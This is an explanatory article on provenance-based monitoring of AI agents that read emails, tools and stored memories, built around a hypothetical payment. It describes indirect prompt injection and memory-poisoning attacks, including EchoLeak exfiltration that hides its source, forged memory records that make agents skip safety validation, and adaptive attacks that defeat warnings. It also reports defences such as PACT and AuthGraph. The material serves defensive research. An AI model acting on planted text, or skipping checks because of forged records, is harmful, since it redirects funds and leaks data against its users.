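# Provenance-based monitoring of the memories and external documents that steer AI agents

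## What provenance-based monitoring checks

A provenance-based monitor records where each piece of text an AI agent reads came from, traces it to the action it influenced, and checks whether its source was entitled to that much influence. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, reading text and calling tools to carry out a user's task. Much of what it reads comes from sources other than the user, such as web pages, emails, tool results, and notes the agent stored in earlier sessions.

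The check matters because agents act on what they read. A misleading web page that would lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer can lead an agent with access to a bank account to send money. In indirect prompt injection, attackers plant text in material the agent reads so that it acts for someone other than its user. In memory poisoning, they plant content that the agent stores and acts on later. Even without an attacker, an agent can send a payment to a closed account because it relied on a note that was accurate when written.

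### How an agent assembles what it reads

In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent, "Pay Alice the amount on her latest invoice." The invoice, which arrived by email, is for 480 euros. The company directory lists Alice's account as A-1. The agent also has a memory store, where it saves text to retrieve in later sessions. There it finds a three-week-old note that Alice now uses account A-2. The agent wrote that note after reading an email from outside the company.

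All of this has to reach the model before it can pay anyone. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first builds a prompt from a system message, definitions of the available tools, the developer's instructions and the user's message. The model then either writes its final reply, which ends the loop, or makes a tool call, a request to run a function with named arguments. After a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the output to the existing prompt and queries the model again. In the payment case, one call might search the mailbox and append the invoice, and a second might append Alice's directory entry. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of calls in a single turn. By then, the user's one sentence is a tiny part of the prompt.

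The usual word for all of that text is context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) that the model receives when it generates its next output. The same post describes agents that hold only file paths or links and load the documents when they need them, and agents that write notes outside the context and retrieve them later. When a conversation grows too long, some agents replace it with a model-written summary. The note about account A-2 entered the context from memory, and once there it may look like something the agent simply knows.

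### Why the model cannot be left to sort it out

Each item in the initial Codex prompt carries a role that marks its source, and the roles rank from system through developer and user to assistant. But the model receives the roles and the text as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass outside data to a database as a parameter, and the database engine will then never run that data as a command. A language model has no equivalent of the parameter. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and developers try to add a distinction between instructions and data afterwards. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using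 its privileges, and doubts that anyone will remove the risk completely.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well a model keeps track of who is speaking by training simple classifiers on its internal activations. The training text was identical except for its role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When the model then read text in the style of one role under the tag of another, the classifiers mostly identified the role that matched the style. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

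*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that probes recovered source markers from the activations of four open models with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, so some trace of the markers survives inside the model. The experiments do not establish that this trace determines whether the model makes a tool call, and control tests ruled out interpreting it as an abstract representation of where text came from. A monitor has to keep its record of sources in software outside the model, because nobody has shown that a model's internal representation of the source controls its actions.

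### Provenance, influence and authority

Provenance is the record of where a piece of text or a value came from and how it was produced. Influence is how much a piece of context changed what the agent did. Authority is the permission a source has to determine a particular part of an action.

In the payment case, the user specified the recipient by naming Alice but left the amount to the invoice. This is delegation, which means leaving a detail or choice for a document or tool to fill in. The invoice must therefore influence the payment, because the agent can't do the job without it. The user did not mention the account either. Suppose the company requires account numbers to come from its directory. Then the outside email, now stored as the three-week-old note, must not determine the account, however recent or plausible it looks.

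| Source | What it contributes | What it may settle |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Pay Alice; use her latest invoice | The recipient, and which document sets the amount |
| Invoice email | 480 euros | The amount |
| Company directory | Account A-1 | The account |
| Memory from the outside email | Account A-2 | Nothing in this payment |

For each row, a provenance-based monitor checks whether the source was entitled to settle that part of the action. If Alice's invoice had also listed an account number, it would still have been entitled to settle only the amount. A single "trusted" or "untrusted" label on the whole email would therefore be wrong for either the amount or the account. The account needs closer monitoring because it is an authority-bearing argument, one that determines where power is directed or what is run, such as a recipient, a file path or a command.

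*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case. A user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and a banking tool supplies her account number. The transfer has to use that number, but supplying it doesn't give the tool authority to choose who gets paid. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. For every tool choice and every argument, the procedure checks separately whether a source has permission to determine it and whether the source's content supports the right value or competes with it. In the paper's example of an agent sending a contract by email, a stale address doesn't compete with the decision to send an email, but it does compete directly with the right value for the recipient field. The paper also separates permission from truth. Even if Alice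 really has moved to account A-2 and the note is correct, the note isn't permitted to redirect the payment. Someone who maintains the directory has to change the entry.

OpenAI uses the word "authority" in a related sense. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, on the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains a Chain of Command that gives each instruction an authority level and puts the higher one first in a conflict. This ranking gives the agent little help with the note about A-2, which states a disputed fact and contains no instruction. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the revised Model Spec of October 2026 does cover a very similar case, in which a model with permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 must still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. According to Clubic, OpenAI concedes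 that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document.

### What happened in a run, and what supports it

A monitor needs a record of the run to apply the question. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on such records and describes two views of them. Execution provenance is a graph of everything in the run. Its nodes are artifacts (a request, an invoice, a memory, a tool's arguments) and events (a lookup, a memory read, a payment call), and each link has a type. Evidence tracing keeps only the links in this graph that show what supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim or action, and what content derives from what. It drops the links that show only cause and procedure.

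Execution provenance and evidence tracing can give different results for the same item. Wang and colleagues note that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. If the agent pays A-2, execution provenance contains a path from the outside email to the note and from the note to the payment. Evidence tracing looks for something that supports the payment, and finds nothing there if Alice never changed banks. Neither view includes the permission itself. Liao and colleagues take it from a rule that the application supplies, and any monitor of this kind needs a similar source.

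The links also differ in how much weight they can bear. Wang and colleagues sort them by how they came to exist:

- The surrounding software can log that the agent fetched the directory entry, and anyone can check that from the log.
- Whether the account number depended on the old note is an inference, which takes a re-run without the note, or some other test, to establish.
- If the agent reports that it took the account from the directory, that is only a declaration. Wang and colleagues rate it weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

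A monitor that mixes the three kinds in one graph and treats them alike will be wrong in ways that are hard to see.

### How the check differs from filters and from audits of the result

The more familiar defence is a filter that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks malicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the company does not rely on such filters because well-developed attacks now resemble social engineering. One attack email from 2025 reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, and in testing it worked half the time with a particular user request. OpenAI argues that spotting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. David C adds that an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways.

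The payment case is even harder for a filter, because the message may contain nothing suspicious. "Alice now uses account A-2" reads the same whether Alice or a thief wrote it. A record of who sent the message at least gives the monitor something to check against the rule for accounts, but somebody must write that rule and keep the record intact.

The other familiar approach is to check the end result, in this case whether the right amount reached the right account. Suppose the directory lookup had failed and the outside email had happened to give the correct account, A-1. The payment would pass any audit of the result, even though the agent had taken the account from an unverified email, and the next such email could name a different account.

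Liao and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden dependence in 450 constructed tasks. They gave open-weight models the full context, then removed one piece of permitted evidence, then also removed the unpermitted competing evidence. In 2.4% of these comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong without the permitted evidence, and right again once the competing evidence was also gone. In the payment case, such an agent would pay A-1 for as long as the directory answers. Telling the model about the source helped only partly. A competing statement marked as trusted lowered the models' score for the right choice by 2.08 on a log-odds scale, and the same statement marked as untrusted still lowered it by 1.10. Because the tasks were written as a stress test, these results cannot be used to estimate how often deployed agents fail this way. The task labels also depend on judgment.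 When three outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the original labels 78.9% of the time.

Most evaluations of defences nonetheless measure results, and many use the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. In each, an agent carries out user tasks while the data its tools return contains an attacker's instructions, and code checks the final state. The first version paired user tasks with attacker tasks in 629 test cases, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, 144 of them in banking.

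Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's intended action happens. In AgentDojo, each pair of a user task and an attacker task counts as one attempt.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with a defence in place, and researchers report it both with and without attacks. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so *SecOPD* warns that high utility can occur alongside high attack success.

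Neither number shows whether a correct payment was based on the wrong source. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain from source to action.

AgentDojo's standard attack is also out of date. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, reports that the old fixed attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard cut the old attack's success rate to zero, but utility without attacks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The benchmark's results on banking tasks are more relevant to Alice's payment. With the older Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defence, the generated attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time where the user had specified everything, 23.2% where the user had left some of it open, and 66.7% where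 the user had left the most to the agent. An agent can finish that last group of tasks only by taking details from what it reads.

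## How documents and memories come to steer an agent

The first task in building a provenance-based monitor is to list every path by which text the user did not write can reach a decision. If the list leaves out a path, the monitor has no record of what came through it and may attribute the effect to some other source. An agent with tools and a memory store can have eight such paths. Five of them bring in text during the current run:

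- a prompt that the user submitted but did not write, for example one that a link filled in
- a web page the agent opens
- an email or shared document
- the result of a tool call, such as a directory lookup
- a message from another agent

The other three carry text over from earlier runs:

- a saved memory, which can be a fact, a preference or a procedure for some task
- a summary of an earlier session
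- the agent's own stored reasoning, such as a log of its decisions and checks

Text from earlier runs is harder to trace because a model has often rewritten it and because the agent now finds it among its own notes.

### How outside text gets stored and comes back

An agent can store outside text without anyone asking it to. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways this happens:

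- An email or web page contains an instruction to remember something, and the agent follows it.
- The agent has a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant, and the model decides that a sentence in a document qualifies.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and a model condenses the history into memory. The prompts for this step typically do not ask it to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart.
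- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, along with any step that an outside document contributed.

Only the instruction to remember looks like a command. Even without it, the agent that pays Alice could have saved account A-2 under a standing policy, because an account number seemed worth keeping.

Agents also differ in how they recall what they stored. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, searches its memory only when the model calls a search function. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the memory is in the model's context for every decision.

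Dash and colleagues ran two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with 3,240 test cases in which a document, email or tool result held planted content. HERMES stored the planted content in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Once stored, the content affected a later session 64.70% of the time on HERMES and 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the overall share of attempts that affected a later session, about 43% on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw.

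The gap in storage was widest for planted statements that read like ordinary facts, with HERMES storing 64.50% of them and OpenClaw 8.33%. Saving memories readily and recalling them automatically helps an agent with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. The comparison covers only one model, and in the email, Slack and web cases the researchers put the planted text directly into the prompt, labeled as external. An agent that fetches the text itself might behave differently.

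### What has happened in deployed products

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Many of the prompts were built into "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked it to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received the whole prompt as the user's own message, so a monitor that trusts everything in the user's turn would miss the planted request.

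Every case Microsoft found involved a real business, so a monitor must also handle slanted or false claims from lawful publishers. The figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft notes that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that its researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier in several cases.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files, let an outsider obtain confidential information by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email reads like normal business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email alongside internal files. The email's text leads Copilot to write confidential details into its answer in a form that sends them to the attacker when the answer appears on screen,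 without the employee clicking anything.

The email also led Copilot not to mention it in the answer, so the employee saw no sign of an outside source. A monitor that relied on the model's citations would have missed the email too. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

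Cisco researchers found a way to compromise the stored memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. They have disclosed the flaw, and the attack no longer works. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler explains that the attacker could influence persistent memory and other content that the agent treats as trusted instructions. One poisoned entry could then spread to later sessions, other users and subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Habler is most concerned about untrusted data mixing with trusted data until nobody can trace it. This is a form of provenance laundering, in which text loses the record of its untrusted origin.

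Researchers, not criminals, found both EchoLeak and MemoryTrap. Companies were using the prompts in Microsoft's report, but Microsoft did not measure how many took effect. These cases show that documents and memories can steer an agent and that some companies try to use them this way, but not how often harm results. Security specialists worry mainly about persistence. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation. A false memory can resurface weeks later in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

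### How often a planted memory changes an action

Controlled experiments do give rates. The experiment closest to Alice's payment is in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), which tested office assistants that read email and calendar invites. In one example, an email announces that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and the user's next message to the colleague goes to the attacker.

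Torres and colleagues put five published memory systems into such an assistant and ran each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each assistant a simulated working week of ordinary messages, then sent planted messages in 16 scenarios, five times each. The assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time. When they recalled it, they acted on it about 60% of the time. The rate was lowest, between 28% and 63% depending on the model, for a memory system that keeps past action plans and treats them as examples rather than facts.

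Detection depended heavily on how the planted messages were worded. A detector built on ChatGPT flagged 85% of those that gave orders, but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts, such as a changed address.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested larger models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They study what they call sleeper memory poisoning. A document leads the assistant to store a false memory about its user, which has little effect until a later conversation touches on the same subject. The attacker controls only the document. The researchers paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations, 200 of which aimed at a later action, such as how the agent runs code or handles files. For those 200, they measured storage directly, and tested recall and use on a sample in separate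 sessions:

| Stage | What happens | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The assistant, or a separate memory program, saves the false memory | 5.5% to 97.0% |
| Recall | A later request on a related subject brings the memory back | 94% to 98% |
| Use | The agent acts on the memory once it is in context | 60% to 89% |
| All stages together | A document ends up changing a later action | 3.0% to 66.0% |

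The 60% to 89% in the paper's abstract applies only to memories that the assistant has already stored and recalled, so the last row is a better guide to risk. The rates in that row vary mostly because of differences in how often memories were stored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of the action-related memories, but once one was in its context, it still acted on it 60% of the time. When the later request was unrelated to the memory, the combined rate was 5% or less, so the note about account A-2 would probably do nothing until someone asked the agent to pay Alice.

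Storage also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a setup modelled on OpenAI's, and less in setups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated some attacks by hand on live web products to see whether they worked outside the test environment. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked, so these counts show that the attacks can also work on live products, but they do not estimate how often they would succeed.

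### Whether correct memories crowd out false ones

Early research often left out the fact that a planted memory has to compete with whatever else the agent has stored. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user on an agent whose users share one memory store. The attacker only asks questions, which lead the agent to write records that, for instance, confuse one patient with another. The agent later uses those records as examples when someone else asks about the patient. On three agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the attacker got records stored 98.2% of the time and changed the agent's reasoning 76.8% of the time.

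In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. They rose again to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, because it was then more likely to retrieve the false ones.

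The test used a single pair of patients, so the exact percentages mean little, but the direction is plausible. It is less clear how far the result carries over, because the health-records agent chose memories by how closely their spelling matched the question, which favoured the correct records. Pulipaka and colleagues also mixed false memories with harmless ones, but a model chose which to recall, and it still recalled at least 94% of the action-related memories when the subject matched. In the payment case, records of earlier payments to A-1 might outweigh the note about A-2, but an agent that has never paid Alice has no such records.

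### Harm that no single entry reveals

Much of the work on defences focuses on the moment a memory is written, when software can inspect and reject it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this catches. Its benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases at three levels of difficulty. The researchers ran these on ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, with three designs of memory store. They ran each case with and without the planted memory, and repeated everything five times. Without planted memories, the agents gave the right response 94.40% of the time. The table gives the share of responses that matched the attacker's aim.

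| Level | How the planted memory works | No defence | Consistency check when the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One entry that is openly harmful | 45.37% | 4.77% |
| L2 | Several entries that are plausible alone and harmful together | 51.73% | 22.54% |
| L3 | One entry that has no effect until a particular task comes up | 76.72% | 27.80% |

Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from what the agent recalled and ran the task again to confirm that those entries had caused the corrupted responses. Between 88.9% and 95.7% of the corrupted responses, depending on the level, became correct.

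The consistency check works well at L1 because the harm is visible in the entry itself. At L2 and L3, the harm appears only later, when the agent combines entries or starts a certain task. With the best combination of defences, corruption fell to 10.7% overall but was still 14.16% at L3.

Planted text corrupted behaviour more often when it arrived in a tool result or a message from another agent than as user input, so a monitor shouldn't treat those paths as internal. The researchers also tested a defence that favours reliable sources when the agent recalls memories. It cut corruption from 51.73% to 17.04% at L2 but only from 76.72% to 71.79% at L3. Ranking sources helps when a better source is available, but a dormant entry may be the only one on its subject.

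Attackers can also exploit the stored reasoning that agents rely on to avoid repeating work. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called FARMA, which plants false records that a safety check has already taken place, then adds more records that appear to corroborate them. An agent that imports patient data skipped its validation step in all 50 trials with each of three models. The attack succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. The researchers think these two agents resisted more often because they had real evidence about the task when they decided.

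FARMA assumes an attacker who can already write to the memory store, for example through a compromised plugin. Such an attacker has much more access than one who can only send an email, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are old. But the experiment still shows a weakness in careless provenance records, because a simple provenance check accepted forged entries whose labels named the agent as their source. A source label is reliable only if the surrounding software sets it and whoever writes the entry cannot.

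Karamchandani and colleagues also built a filter for forged reasoning, which cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6%. In a preliminary test, however, it gave little protection against an attacker who knew its rules and reworded the entries. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) instead checks the claims in memory against a record that only the software executing the agent's actions can write.

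### How far current models resist on their own

Recent models resist planted instructions fairly well. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, indirect prompt injections had average success rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Both companies have since released newer models.

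Averages like these conceal large differences between settings, and an attacker can try more than once. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

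All of these tests measure whether a model follows an instruction planted in what it reads, and they are a poor guide to what happens when an agent stores a false statement and recalls it later. When Torres and colleagues tried a standard AgentDojo injection on their office assistants, it almost always failed against most of the memory systems. Plain false statements that the assistants stored and later recalled succeeded much more often.

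Developers can also tell the model where text came from and ask it to be careful. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four prompt-based defences of this kind. One wrapped outside text in tags that marked it as untrusted and reminded the model not to form memories from it. With this defence, four of the six models stored fewer than 5% of the false memories in the 500 cases about the assistant's general behaviour, but GPT-5.4 stored 69.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 78.8%.

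A warning that the researchers refined automatically did better at first, keeping the rate at or below 6.2% on all six models. When they let the attacker adapt to the warning, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6 and from 0.4% to more than 20% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored nothing in either test. A prompt-level defence leaves the model to decide how to use the information about the source, so a developer who changes models may lose the protection without noticing.

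### The paths in Alice's payment

The payment case uses three of the eight paths: the invoice email, the directory lookup and the saved memory. The other five could also be open, depending on which tools and stores the developer has connected.

| Path | What it could bring into this payment | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the user did not write | Nothing here, because the user typed the request; a prefilled link could have named another payee | The recipient |
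| Web page | Payment details on a site that appears to be Alice's | The account |
| Email or shared document | The invoice for 480 euros | The amount, and the account if the invoice lists one |
| Tool result | The directory entry with account A-1 | The account |
| Message from another agent | An invoice-processing agent's report of what Alice is owed and where to send it | The amount and the account |
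| Saved memory | The three-week-old note about account A-2 | The account |
| Session summary | A line saying that Alice has changed accounts, with no mention of the email | The account |
| Stored reasoning | A log entry saying that the agent has already verified A-2 | Whether the agent consults the directory at all |

The other agent's report, the saved memory and the session summary could all derive from the same outside email. If all three give A-2, the agent may have only one source for it. A monitor has to trace each one back to its origin before counting them as separate sources.

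## Deciding which source may settle which part of an action

Once a monitor has a list of the paths into an action, it needs a rule about which parts of the action each source may settle. The rule has to treat each argument of a tool call separately. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to determine the body of the email, which is the summary, but it must not determine the recipient, or anyone who can edit the page could redirect the email.

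Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* to introduce PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a monitor that gives every tool a contract. The contract lists the conditions a value must meet before it can fill each argument.

### Why one label for the whole call fails

Many earlier defences make a single decision about each call. Fan and colleagues use two emails to prove that this cannot work in general. In the legitimate email, the recipient comes from the user and the body from a web page. In the attack, both come from the web page.

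Their whole-call monitor labels each tool as high or low risk and blocks a high-risk call if any argument falls below a trust threshold. Both emails contain web text, so if the email tool is high risk, the monitor blocks both, including the one the user wanted. If the tool is low risk, the monitor allows both, including the attack. A rule that checks only the recipient distinguishes the two emails.

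The proof shows that such pairs of calls exist, but measuring how much they matter takes a benchmark. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo with each one in the same monitoring software, FORGE. One policy comes from FIDES, a system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and refuses any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The other checks where each argument came from. In both cases, FORGE also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results.

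Without attacks, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the whole-context policy and 62.5% under the argument policy. Attacks succeeded 0.6% and 0.9% of the time, respectively, a difference within the variation between runs. With the repeated request and no policy, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Checking arguments therefore recovered a little over half of the task completion lost under the whole-context policy.

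### What a PACT contract contains

Each argument has one of six roles, and the role sets how much trust a value needs.

| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | User |
| Command | Shell command, database query that changes data | User or trusted, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | Trusted |
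| Content | Message body, summary, report | External text is acceptable |
| Selector | Record number, filter, search handle | Set for each tool, conservatively |
| Control | Overwrite switch, test-run switch | Set for each tool, conservatively |

PACT ranks sources on four levels. Constants from the surrounding software, labeled "trusted", rank highest. The user's instructions come next, followed by structured results from internal tools. External material, such as web pages, emails and retrieved files, ranks lowest.

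Every value carries a tag with its trust level, the sources that contributed to it and any unmet obligations, such as a pending approval. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the lower of their trust levels and keeps all the sources and obligations of both. Ordinary processing can therefore never raise a value's trust.

Just before a tool runs, a gate checks every argument. For a value v and an argument i, it requires that:

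- τ(v) ≥ τᵢ, meaning that the value's trust reaches the argument's minimum
- O(v) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅, meaning that none of the value's sources is on the argument's list of forbidden origins
- B(v) ∪ Rᵢ ⊆ Discharged, meaning that no obligation from the value or the argument is still open

A single failed check blocks the call. The list of forbidden origins catches a case that the trust level misses. If an internal tool reformats text from a web page, the result may get the trust level of internal tool output. The web page is still among its sources, so the check will reject it for any argument that forbids web origins.

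A team can write its contracts in stages, because they come in four levels of precision. At L0, the gate blocks a call unless every argument is fully trusted. L1 sets one threshold for all the arguments of a given kind of tool. L2 applies a separate requirement to each role, and L3 adds a way to lift a restriction in a particular case. Fan and colleagues prove that each refinement never increases the number of blocked calls and never lets a source fill an authority-bearing argument that the coarser contract would have denied it. The proof assumes that the contracts are correct and that the source tags are conservative.

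The L3 mechanism is a scoped certificate. A procedure that the contract names in advance examines the value and issues the certificate, which specifies the failed condition, the roles it covers and a ceiling on the trust it can confer. The certified value keeps all its original sources, so a later check can still find them. Issuing the certificate is a form of endorsement, a recorded event in which an entitled party raises the trust of one value for one use.

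A careless procedure for deciding which source may settle which part of an action would defeat the monitoring. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) gives a design rule for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Asking a second model whether the name is right would be unsafe, because text in the post could persuade that model to approve it.

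Instead, a component that never sees the post works out the expected answer from trusted sources, and ordinary code compares the two. An attacker can make this comparison fail but cannot get a value of their choice past it.

### How PACT performed

When given the correct source of every value, PACT blocked every attack at all four levels. Utility rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2. It stayed at 100% at L3, so this test could not show a benefit from certificates. When Fan and colleagues removed the roles in a separate controlled test, utility fell from 100% to 40% and security did not improve.

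They then ran PACT on all of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 27 attack tasks. This time, software wrote the 74 contracts from the tools' descriptions and inferred where each value came from. On the three models that the paper calls strongest, PACT reached 100% security and 38.1% to 46.4% utility. Its utility was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than that of CaMeL, a stricter design, at the same security.

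| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, PACT | Security, no defence | Security, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

PACT's 100% security is only a small improvement. The figures without a defence correspond to 26 or 24 of the 27 attacks failing, so PACT stopped one or three more. For the other two models, the paper's text gives 96.3% security with PACT and its table gives 100%, a difference of one attack. The utility figures are more informative because they cover more tasks.

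These agents also failed more than 40% of the tasks without a monitor, so PACT itself lowered task success by only 4 to 13 points. Fan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between the controlled and the full runs to the automatic inference. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4%. Wrong roles made PACT block legitimate calls, and wrong sources mostly affected tasks that carried text from a web page to an email. Errors that gave a tool's output too much trust were the most serious, because no later step corrects them.

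A program that consistently misreads one type of argument is more dangerous than one that makes scattered mistakes. Security was still 88%, with some help from additional policies, when the researchers mislabelled half of all roles at random. It fell to 40% when they mislabelled every target as content.

Such misreadings are plausible, since an argument called "query" can be search text in one tool and a command that deletes records in another. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that its own role inference, tested on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. A missed argument skips the strict check.

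Someone who knows the tools should therefore review the roles, at least for tools that move money or run code. The work need not take long: in a seven-day trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls, but the trial was too small to show how often it would fail in wider use.

Even a perfect contract leaves content arguments open to attack. The main test by Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct roles and the user's intent. None of 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded, but 24 of 32 attacks on content and payload arguments did. An attacker who cannot change the recipient of an email may still put a phishing link in its subject line. PACT also does not cover attacks that lead the agent to pick a dangerous tool and call it with trusted values.

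### When the source is permitted and the value is still wrong

General contracts for each tool are not enough, because what a source may do also depends on the request. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which writes a rule for each task. Before the agent reads anything, a separate planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. For every security-critical argument, this model names the tools whose results may supply the value.

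In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a planted flight code, EVIL-123, and the agent tries to book it. The rule accepts flight codes only from the flight search, where EVIL-123 does not appear, so AuthGraph blocks the booking. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent still completed 76% of its tasks. AuthGraph does not protect against an attacker who has poisoned the flight search.

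A rule about sources also accepts every value that a permitted source contains. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. No attack is involved, and the directory is a legitimate source of addresses, so the rule accepts the address.

The researchers built 50 cases in which a trusted source supplied the wrong value, and a monitor that checked only provenance let all 50 through. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 and allowed the 50 legitimate requests paired with them. For this test, they gave IntentFlow the correct interpretation of every request and a hand-written list that matched phrases like "my manager" to addresses. A deployed system would have to work out the interpretation itself.

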